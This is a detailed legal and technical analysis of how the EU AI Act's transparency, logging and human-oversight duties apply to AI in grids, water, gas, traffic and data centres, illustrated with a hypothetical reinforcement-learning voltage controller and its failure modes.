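# EU AI Act transparency and human-oversight duties for AI in critical infrastructure

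## The law, the networks and the people who run them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its strictest rules concern AI that helps to run electricity grids, gas and water supply, heating networks, road traffic and digital infrastructure such as data centres. Article 13 requires such systems to come with information that their users can act on, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. Both articles will apply to new infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027. They matter most to operators, the people in control rooms who monitor and steer a network around the clock. If an AI system starts to fail, its operator has to notice, work out roughly what is wrong and take over in time.

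The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet many requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. One of the Commission's examples of high risk is an AI safety component in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger life and health. Limited-risk systems carry lighter disclosure duties (a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine), and most AI falls into the lowest level, which carries hardly any duties.

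The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, based on product law, covers AI in goods such as medical devices, which an outside body must check before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include infrastructure. An AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk under Annex III only if it is a safety component, roughly a part that protects people or property or whose failure would endanger them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

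### Provider and deployer

Most duties under the Act fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Article 3*, a copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the current, amended definitions. In the simple case, a software firm sells a control system to a network company, the business or public body that runs the grid, pipes or roads. The software firm is the provider and must meet the design and information requirements, and the network company is the deployer.

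Many network companies write their own tools. Because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", a grid company that builds a controller for its own control room is both provider and deployer. The same is true if it pays a contractor to build the controller and then runs it under its own name. The company must then supply itself with instructions for use, the document in which a provider tells a deployer what the system does and where it fails. With no outside seller involved, operators could find it easier to get answers from the engineers, but the system's weaknesses could also go unrecorded.

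A deployer can also later become a provider. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A network company would do the last of these if it bought a general forecasting model and built it into a safety function. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to help in that situation, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A network company that ignores such a warning takes on all of a provider's duties and has no right under this rule to learn from the seller how the product fails.

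The Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. Below, the word has only its control-room meaning, which is the person at the desk.

### When the duties begin

The Act's rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The legislators mainly cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

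The change entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records a vote in Parliament on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July. Secondary sources differ on when the change became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption.

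The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the duties start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For infrastructure, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027, and *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, interprets it the same way. The draft guidelines give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 because they predate the final amendment. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers identical units sold later. If a vendor lawfully installs the first copy of a controller in November 2027, it may still sell identical copies in 2029 to companies that have never used it before, and none of these copies has to satisfy Article 13 or Article 14.

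It is unclear exactly which changes would end the exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the Act's preamble, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system that predates the duties will usually have had no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. Neither the recital nor the definition settles whether, for example, retraining an exempt controller every spring on the past year's grid data would count.

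Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This plainly covers a city's traffic department, but a city-owned water company is a harder case because Article 3 does not define "public authority". A private grid company has no deadline for an old controller that has not been altered.

### How people supervise a network

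Gas, water, traffic and electricity networks are controlled in similar ways. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with German, Dutch, British and other partners, describes their control systems as a stack of levels. The bottom level consists of field devices, which are the sensors that measure pressure, flow or voltage and the valves, switches and motors that change them. The next level consists of local controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate one piece of the process, such as a pump that must hold a tank at a set level. Above them, supervisory software gathers the measurements from many sites, shows them on screens and sends commands back down. Planning and business systems are at the top.

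Protection devices are somewhat separate from this stack. On a power line, a protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a short circuit, with no command from the control room. Gas networks have relief valves that open at a set pressure, and traffic signals have monitors that shut down a junction's lights if two conflicting directions turn green together. These devices act faster than any person could. They protect equipment and the people near it, which is a narrower job than keeping the supply running. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too, so a grid can black out even when every protection device works as designed.

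On an ordinary shift, automation does most of the regulating, while the operator watches a summary of the network, deals with alarms, adjusts targets, opens and closes switches remotely, telephones power stations or neighbouring control rooms and sends out repair crews. Nearly everything the operator knows about the network comes from sensors. How much the operator does by hand varies by task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) describes voltage control in electricity transmission as still mostly manual. Power stations followed a voltage schedule that the grid company had set in advance, while other devices responded to local measurements, an operator's command or a central optimisation program.

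### Advice, approval and action

AI can be used at several points in this arrangement, and the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover all of them. It includes machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A relay with a fixed threshold presumably falls outside the definition because it infers nothing.

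An advisory tool warns or recommends. For example, it might predict that the voltage at one substation will pass its limit in twenty minutes and suggest a remedy, which the operator can carry out with the usual commands or reject. A more automated system prepares the command itself and sends it once the operator approves. An AI controller sends the command without approval, and the operator sees on the screen that it has done so. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of both models that offer recommendations to support operators' decisions and local controllers that run small pre-trained models to balance loads or hold a known safe state. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

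The effect of an AI system's mistake depends on how automated the system is. If the system only gives advice, a mistake causes harm only when a person follows bad advice or relies on the system for an alarm it fails to raise. If the system controls the network directly, a bad action affects the network before anyone reviews it. Systems whose actions need a person's approval fall between these two, depending on how thoroughly that person checks each action before approving it.

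### An example: a controller for grid voltage

In a hypothetical case, a network company buys an AI controller to keep the voltage at each of ten substations in one part of its high-voltage grid between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Voltage that is too high damages insulation, and voltage that is too low can in the worst case lead to an uncontrolled voltage collapse.

It can adjust the voltage by changing transformer taps or switching reactors. Taps are connection points along a transformer's winding. Moving from one to the next changes the ratio between the voltages on the transformer's two sides and shifts the voltage on this grid by about 1.25 per cent. A reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing work. Voltage largely depends on reactive power, so switching a reactor in lowers the voltage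 nearby. This is useful at night, when lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

Once a minute the controller reads the voltages, the line flows and the positions of taps, reactors and breakers. It then moves one tap by one step, switches one reactor, or does nothing. The operator does not approve each action, but sees the measured voltages and a list of the controller's recent actions, and can switch it off. Simple local regulators then take over as fallback control and move the taps towards fixed targets, while the reactors stay as they are until the operator switches them by hand. Relays that guard against overvoltage work independently throughout.

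The controller learned its job by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in a simulated grid. At each step the learning program observes the state of the grid, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many thousands of steps, it learns to choose the actions that earn higher rewards. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented a system of this kind named Grid Mind, which adjusted generators and left switchable devices such as reactors for later work. Each of its actions set all the generators at once. Five generators with five settings each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible actions, and the number grows rapidly on larger grids. Thayer and Overbye let their controller change one device at a time, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 actions plus the option of doing nothing. The invented controller follows their design.

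### What failure can look like

Very different faults in such a controller can look the same to control-room operators, whose screens show the taps moving but not why. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this lack of explainability as a risk in itself because it makes errors hard to diagnose and lengthens recovery.

Wrong inputs are the most obvious cause. Suppose a voltage sensor sticks at 0.94 while the true value is 1.00. The controller raises the tap one step, but the reading does not change, so a minute later the controller raises the tap again. After five minutes the true voltage is above 1.06 and outside its limit, but the operator's screen, fed by the same sensor, still shows low voltage. The agencies advise training staff to check an AI system's output against other instruments. Here, staff would compare the stuck reading with those from neighbouring substations.

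A controller can also meet a situation unlike its training. When Thayer and Overbye rebuilt the Grid Mind experiment on a standard test grid of 14 nodes, the trained program corrected the voltages in all 5,000 test cases. It used only two of its 3,125 actions, because every case began with some voltages too high and no level of demand in the simulation pushed one too low. The perfect score therefore didn't show how the program would handle low voltage. When the researchers also took a line out of service in each case, success fell to 83.8 per cent, and in some of the failures the program repeated one action, or cycled through the same few, until the simulation ended. The grid was small and simulated, and the method dates from 2019, so the percentage is no guide to a product on sale in 2027. The looping still matters because an operator could spot it without knowing anything about the model.

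A badly chosen objective is harder to see. The Grid Mind program earned 100 points if every voltage was within limits, lost 50 if any was moderately outside and lost 100 if any was far outside. Raising a voltage from 0.93 to 0.945 is useful, but the program lost the same 50 points whether it did that or left the voltage alone. The scheme also gave no reward for keeping capacity free for emergencies, as good voltage control does. A controller rewarded for voltage alone may use up its taps and reactors by early evening. Every reading on the operator's screen would then be within limits, but the controller would have no capacity left to respond if a line tripped.

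Finally, an AI controller can conflict with an automatic regulator that a neighbouring network company runs near the shared border. When the AI controller raises a transformer tap, the neighbour's regulator may respond by lowering one, and the two can keep correcting each other. This wears out the switches and shifts the voltage for customers on both sides, even though each device may be working as its maker promised. Switching off either device would stop the cycle, but the operator can switch off only its own, and must first realise that a second device is involved.

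## Which infrastructure AI the text covers

Articles 13 and 14 will cover a grid controller only if it counts as a high-risk AI system, no matter how heavily the grid relies on it.

### Purpose and dangerous failure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems that a provider intends as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover oil pipelines, hydrogen networks or AI in the nuclear part of a power station, although the European Commission accepts that AI in the station's electrical equipment could be covered. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "safety component".

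Under Article 3(14), an AI system can qualify as a safety component by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. It qualifies by purpose if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, as with a program that closes a valve when it detects a gas leak. It qualifies by failure if a malfunction would endanger them, regardless of the provider's intent. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save energy. Its purpose is not safety, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would cause only discomfort or expense. The example concerns products, but Article 3(14) also applies to infrastructure.

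The July 2026 amendments added the sentence that ties a safety function to the system's intended purpose. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union explained that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. The amendments also added three paragraphs to Article 6, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, two of which matter for infrastructure. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". For example, a program that runs a water company's pumps when electricity is cheap is a safety component under Article 6(1b) if a fault could empty the tank that feeds a town's fire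 hydrants, even though the program looks like pure optimisation.

Article 3(14) mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so the wording supports two readings for an optimiser whose failure could wreck a transformer but hurt nobody. Article 6(1a) may exclude the optimiser, and nothing in Article 6(1b) would bring it back into scope. But Article 3(14) treats damage to property as a safety matter, so arguably the optimiser is not confined to "non-safety related aspects" and the exclusion does not apply.

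Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. Providers also define the intended purpose through the instructions for use, the technical documentation and whatever they tell customers. The European Commission does not accept a contract clause ruling out high-risk uses if the provider's other material promotes them. For example, a vendor that calls its voltage controller an efficiency tool in the contract is unlikely to avoid high-risk classification if its brochure promises that the controller prevents voltage collapse. Providers have less control over classification based on failure, which depends on how the system is built and what happens when it goes wrong.

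### Recital 55 and the main controller

Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres, which can keep running when the alarm is broken.

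Read literally, the recital would exclude any AI that a network needs to function. An AI controller that ran every pump in a water network could not be a safety component, because the water would not flow without it, while a small pressure monitor beside it would be one. The best argument for this reading is that both of the recital's examples are add-on devices. But a recital cannot override the article it helps to interpret, and Article 6(1b) makes no exception for systems that a network needs.

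The literal reading would also have the perverse effect of removing the legal duties when operators lose their fallback. The voltage controller in the example has simple local regulators as a fallback, so the grid can function without it and the recital does not exclude it. If the network company scrapped the regulators, the controller would become necessary and the recital would exclude it.

The European Commission has not applied the recital consistently in three examples under the same heading of *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its help site for the Act. It lists as high-risk a detector that spots heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, which it describes as "not needed" for managing those structures and "comparable to an emergency button". Yet one of its reasons for excluding a traffic analytics platform is that traffic systems can function without it. It also lists as high-risk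 AI that adjusts traffic lights, which is about the closest thing road traffic has to a main controller.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

An AI system that falls under point 2 can still escape high-risk status through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning inspection reports into database entries.
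- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A network company might use a system to compare last month's switching decisions with earlier practice as a quality check, and that could meet the condition on decision patterns. If the system also rated individual operators, it would lose the exemption.

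The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A tool that supplies general background can count as preparatory, but one that recommends what to do in a specific case cannot. Providers cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to take part, or by splitting a system into modules that look harmless individually. If a voltage controller had separate modules for forecasting, ranking possible tap changes and sending commands, the provider would have to classify them together.

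McCann FitzGerald expect the Article 6(3) exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the infrastructure does more than a minor task. That seems right. Most infrastructure tools that avoid the duties will not need the exemption, because they will not count as safety components.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, about seven weeks before the date of the amending regulation, and the part on products still quotes the old Article 3(14). According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the public could comment until 23 July. The help site still labelled the text a draft in September. *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, an article by the Florence School of Regulation, a research and training centre in Italy, expected the final version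 by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The draft already ties a safety function to the provider's purpose and excludes optimisation, much as the amended Act does. For infrastructure, however, it does not take Article 6(1b) into account.

The European Commission's main test is whether the AI itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and thereby averts physical harm to people or damage to property. It accepts six functions:

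- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect
- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

An AI system counts "only if" it performs one of these functions. The list does not include systems that are dangerous only when they fail, so the flame optimiser would count in a household boiler, but a comparable optimiser in a gas network might not.

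Point 2 covers only systems that a provider intends as safety components. The provider intends the system to do a particular job, and under Article 6(1b), some jobs make a system a safety component because of what happens when it fails. The Commission's position has some support, since providers don't intend their systems to malfunction. But the article is binding, unlike the guidelines, so a provider that relied on the Commission's list alone would be taking a legal risk. Authorities would probably follow the list too until a court corrected it.

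Physical integrity is also a narrower concern than continuity of supply, because a blackout can leave every line and transformer intact. In discussing traffic analytics, the Commission distinguishes an effect on a service's availability from a harmful outcome. Yet elsewhere in the draft it says infrastructure AI is regulated because of the danger to life and health on a large scale and the disruption of social and economic activity, both of which a long blackout causes.

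The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is sensible, but almost every network has protection devices, so hardly any AI systems would remain in scope if any backup were enough to exclude them. A backup should presumably count only if it covers the particular fault. A relief valve, for example, protects a gas pipe against excess pressure but not against corrosion.

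### Critical entities and cybersecurity

Under the draft guidelines, an AI system is high-risk under point 2 only if its user is a critical entity. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same system is out of scope at a company without that status. Operators at a small, undesignated grid company could therefore work with the same controller and the same faults as operators at a large, designated one, but have no right to the same information.

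The European Commission derives this condition from Article 3(62) of the Act, which uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. That definition depends on whether an asset is necessary for an essential service. Making the condition depend on the official status of the company that uses the asset is the Commission's own interpretation, and a court might not follow it.

Providers must classify a system before they sell it, but a network company need not tell suppliers that it is a critical entity. The Commission responds that providers may build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical company can require compliance in its tender without giving the reason. That may work for a national grid company placing a large order, but a small heating company buying a standard product has less influence over its supplier.

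AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside point 2. The Commission's examples include a decoy system that attracts attackers and a monitor that searches a grid's communication networks for intruders. The Commission notes that the monitor works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. An AI system that blocked suspicious commands to circuit breakers would be hard to describe as solely a cybersecurity tool, because a mistake could stop an operator from opening a breaker in an emergency.

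### The examples compared

The table lists most of the examples on the European Commission's help site. The site gives no example of an excluded system for water, or of a high-risk system for gas or heating.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in cloud computing centres | Load prediction, network optimisation, handling of trouble tickets |
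| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights, detecting heavy objects on weak bridges, linking water levels to lock management, live translation between control centre and drivers | Traffic-flow analytics, predictive maintenance |
| Water | Pressure sensing, predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | – |
| Gas | – | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | – | Patrol robots that only detect |
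| Electricity | Perimeter surveillance, anomaly detection for critical functions | Demand forecasts, outage warnings, anomaly detection that an operator checks, imbalance forecasts, cybersecurity monitoring |

Fire alarm control is the easiest example to accept, because its whole purpose is to protect people and the building, and a missed fire could kill someone. The traffic-light example is also easy to accept. In explaining a related system that controls signals and communicates with road users, the Commission lists what a malfunction could cause, including gridlock, blocked ambulances and more accidents at busy junctions. This explanation relies on the consequences of failure, but the Commission's own list of six functions does not allow for that reasoning.

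The Commission treats detection unevenly. It classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, even though the sensor only measures and someone or something else has to respond. It does not class the patrol robot in a heating plant as high-risk, on the ground that the robot can only detect and cannot intervene. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission counts monitoring and detection as safety functions. The difference may be that a water network depends on its pressure readings all the time, while a robot on a fixed round adds to other checks, but the Commission does not say so.

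Maintenance raises a similar difficulty. The Commission excludes the tool for gas pipelines because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. But the list of safety functions includes finding worn parts if neglect could directly cause harm. A gas company might stop inspecting its pipes on a fixed schedule and dig only where the AI's results indicated a problem. If the AI then rated a corroded section as sound, the independent safety systems might not prevent a leak. Using the tool this way would make it much more important to safety, and the Commission's example does not cover that change.

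The inclusion of perimeter surveillance of electricity sites is also awkward, because the Commission states that a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties is not a safety component. Cameras and drone-control systems at a substation mostly protect it from third parties.

### Anomaly detectors in a grid control room

The examples conflict most directly over AI that detects anomalies in grid data. The European Commission treats an anomaly detector as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. It does not treat as high-risk a tool that detects anomalies, predicts outages and warns the control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent the outages, or anomaly detection whose results an operator checks.

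Suppose a tool detects that power flows on one group of lines are drifting as they did before earlier overloads, and shows the operator a warning. The tool appears to be high-risk under the Commission's descriptions because it supports a decision about load distribution. But a provider could also cite the Commission to argue that it is not high-risk, because it warns of a possible outage that the operator can prevent by switching loads, and the operator checks the result.

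How far the grid depends on the tool separates the examples better than timing does. The Commission says that the results of the operator-checked tool may serve to improve grid operation later, which is less urgent than a live warning, but its explanation also covers anomalies found "when operating electricity grids", and the outage warning is itself live. On dependence, the Commission calls the outage warning one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation, though it does not say that the high-risk detector has to be essential. Dependence can also grow without any change to the software, for instance if a company retires its older alarms after two good years with the new tool.

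The Commission adds that the warning tool does not cause an outage by wrongly predicting one. This argument covers only false alarms. A missed warning is more serious if operators have come to rely on the tool, and the Commission expressly counts false negatives as failures in the part on products.

The electricity examples are also hard to reconcile with the general part on Annex III. In the examples, one of the main reasons for excluding a tool is that an operator checks its output or decides what to do. In the general part, however, the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls under the Annex, because it does not change the system's purpose.

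### Classifying three systems

The voltage controller described earlier adjusts transformer taps and reactors by itself. Its provider could argue that it automates a routine job. Local voltage regulators can take over from it, and independent relays guard against overvoltage. It would then resemble the Commission's demand forecaster, which is not high-risk because "core safety functions are handled separately".

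The opposing argument is that a controller that keeps voltage within limits has a protective purpose, even if the brochure describes it differently, because those limits exist to prevent damaged insulation and voltage collapse. The European Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, even though traffic lights may also have independent protection devices. The voltage controller's backups are also incomplete. Its relays guard only against high voltage, and its fallback regulators take over only after someone switches the controller off. If a sensor wrongly reported high voltage, the controller could keep lowering the taps and push the grid towards collapse.

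The case for treating the controller as high-risk is stronger under the Act itself than under the draft guidelines. It rests mainly on Article 6(1b) and would require showing that a fault could cause a collapse or dangerous overvoltage before other protection acted, and that the resulting blackout would endanger people directly enough to count. The case would be much weaker if a separate device blocked every command that would take a voltage out of range. The Act does not specify how direct the link between the blackout and the danger must be, but the Commission wants it to be very direct.

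In an advisory version, the same model would recommend a tap change and the operator would enter the command. The outage-warning example suggests that this is not high-risk, since the tool does not act and only adds to the operator's options. Article 6(1a) also excludes user assistance, at least where it is unrelated to safety. But the model would have the same protective purpose as before, and the Commission accepts that human involvement does not change a purpose. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not help the provider either, because the tool makes a specific recommendation.

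The advisory tool would probably not be high-risk under the draft guidelines. Under Article 6(1b), the answer would depend largely on whether the operator could realistically catch a bad recommendation. An operator who receives one suggestion an hour and has an independent voltage reading can check it, but one who receives a suggestion every minute during a storm may do little more than pass commands along, in which case the tool is effectively an AI controller.

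A data-centre cooling optimiser sets fan speeds and water temperatures to reduce the electricity bill. This is plainly performance optimisation, and the Commission excludes similar systems that optimise digital networks. If the optimiser fails, servers normally slow down or switch themselves off before they overheat badly. The failure would then interrupt service and perhaps damage equipment, but Article 6(1b) does not mention property.

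An ordinary cooling optimiser is probably not high-risk. The best argument for treating it as high-risk comes from the European Commission's boiler example, in which an energy-saving system counted as a safety component because of what a fault could do. A cooling fault might start a fire or shut down computers that hospitals or emergency services need. However, the fire would have to be a realistic possibility, and the harm to patients is less direct than the Commission appears to require for infrastructure. If the optimiser also detected dangerous hot spots and triggered the emergency shutdown, it would no longer be used solely for optimisation, and this conclusion would change.

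### Whether the scope should be narrow or broad

Before the draft appeared, Eurelectric (2025), the electricity industry's European association, asked for the high-risk class to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It argued that a broad interpretation would add compliance work without adding safety. It warned that documentation and logging could make projects unprofitable, and that companies without the staff to comply might have to shut down useful algorithms. If a company switched off a good outage warning for that reason, its operators would be worse off. The summary of Eurelectric's response gives no cost figures, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen.

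The German engineering society VDE was more concerned with clarity. In *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025), its power engineering branch called the Act's definition of AI very broad and asked for a technical one. Ralf Petri, the branch's managing director, also wanted the classification of high-risk uses "tightened up", arguing that clear requirements are easier to enforce. This suggests he wanted a sharper boundary, not necessarily a smaller class. The industry has since got much of the narrowing it wanted through Article 6(1a) and the Commission's exclusion of supportive tools, but the anomaly detection examples show that the boundary is still not sharp.

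The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often make the opposite complaint, that the definition of a safety component is too narrow. Their example is demand-side management, which shifts customers' electricity use to suit the grid. Each decision looks like a matter of convenience or cost saving, but if a fault in one AI system switched on 200,000 heat pumps drawing 3 kilowatts each, it would add 600 megawatts of demand, about as much as a large power-station unit produces. The Commission lists demand response among the electricity services that point 2 can cover, but such a system would probably fail the Commission's test of direct physical protection.

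The Florence School's article predates the amended definition, and Article 6(1b) now strengthens the case for a broad scope. A fault in the heat-pump system could endanger people if it caused a blackout, whatever purpose the provider had chosen. Supporters of a narrow scope can reply that grids keep reserves for sudden changes in demand and already fall under other rules. That reply is convincing for a system with 2,000 heat pumps and much less so for one with 200,000, but neither the Act nor the draft guidelines sets a size threshold.

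## What the transparency duty requires operators to be told

If a controller is high-risk, Article 13 governs both its design and the documents that come with it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand.

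The deployer is the network company, not the operator. A provider could send the instructions to the company's engineering department, and Article 13 would not require anyone to pass them on to the control room. Whether operators receive them depends on the company's own duties, one of which became weaker in July 2026. The amended Article 4, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

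The phrase "use it appropriately" suits an advisory tool better than a controller. An operator can weigh a recommended tap change before acting on it, but a controller's output is the tap change itself, which has already happened by the time the operator sees it. Interpreting that output mostly means judging from the controller's last few actions whether to leave it running.

### The contents of the instructions

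Article 13(3) sets out the minimum contents of the instructions for use, starting with the provider's name and contact details. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a requirement unrelated to any AI-specific risk, though an operator might need those details urgently if a controller malfunctions.

The provider must then state the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, based on its tests. It must also state any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels. Separately, it must describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use or under foreseeable misuse. For a grid company, the accuracy requirement is broader than this second one because it applies even where the only likely damage is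 to a transformer.

The provider must describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output, and give information that helps deployers interpret that output, only "where applicable". It must provide input data specifications and relevant information about the training and test data only "when appropriate".

*Towards transparent AI*, by Moreira, Freitas and Novais, criticises the phrase "where applicable" as unclear. It could mean wherever an explanation is technically possible, or only where the field of use or another law requires one. On the first reading, a provider that chose a neural network nobody can explain would have less to disclose than a competitor with a simpler model. Article 13(1) partly limits this, because deployers must still be able to interpret the output.

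The instructions must also list changes that the provider had already planned by the initial conformity assessment. If the provider retrains a controller every spring, operators would learn from this list that its behaviour may change after retraining. The remaining items are the human oversight measures (including technical aids for interpreting output), the necessary hardware, the expected lifetime, the maintenance schedule and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

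It is hard to be both concise and complete. Moreira and colleagues favour a short, simple explanation first, with more detail for experts on request. In a control room, this could mean a single page at the desk and a thicker manual for the engineers. Article 13 allows this arrangement but does not require it.

### What goes to the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider to write a separate technical file for the authorities that check compliance. According to Moreira and colleagues, the file describes the system's design, "general logic", algorithms and data, and how the provider trained and modified the system. Article 13 does not give the network company a right to this file.

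This matters when a system's objective is badly chosen, as with the Grid Mind scoring rule, which left out spare capacity. Such a rule would presumably appear in the technical file as part of the system's general logic. Scoring rules are not on Article 13's list, although a conscientious provider would report the rule's consequences as a limitation of performance.

Beyond the file, authorities can obtain data sets and in certain cases source code, but they must keep what they receive confidential, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of the training course *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*. Söderlund, in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency" and argues that it may reduce the problem of opaque AI, though several challenges remain. It could help an inspector find a design fault before or after an incident, but it does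 little for an operator during one, because the inspector cannot freely share the provider's secrets with the control room.

### The logging duty

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider monitor the product after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation. The article specifies in detail what the logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a voltage controller has to work out which events are relevant.

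*Record Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes. An engineer could use such a log to reconstruct which voltages the controller read and which tap it moved, but not why it moved that tap instead of using a reactor. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *Obligations on providers* that logs must be kept for at least six months, which is long enough for most fault investigations but too short to compare one winter with the next.

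*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of this kind are not enough for compliance where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, if an operator sees a tap moving repeatedly and assumes that an engineer is testing the controller, the log would show the tap movements but not the assumption. This is a good reason to record more, but the legal argument is weaker, because Article 12 requires traceability of the system's functioning, not of the people around it.

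### Whether the provider must explain single actions

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (Maxwell and Dumas, 2023) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system works as a whole, from local ones, which concern a specific output. For the voltage controller, a global explanation might be that it uses taps rather than reactors when both would work, and a local one might be that it raised a tap at 02:14 because substation 4 read 0.94.

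Scholars disagree about whether Article 13 requires local explanations or only good documentation. Much of the debate concerns the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, which called deployers "users" but already required that they be able to interpret a system's output.

Maxwell and Dumas concluded that the draft's transparency duties concerned global explanations, which providers would give through technical documentation and instructions. Moreira and colleagues take a similar view of the final Act. A provider writes the instructions before the system runs, so they need not cover how much each input counted in a particular case. Panigutti and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argued that the draft neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black-box systems. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve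 their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI decision to be explainable. They acknowledged that some people read "interpret" as imposing such a duty, and asked for clarification. The final Article 13 still uses the word without explaining it.

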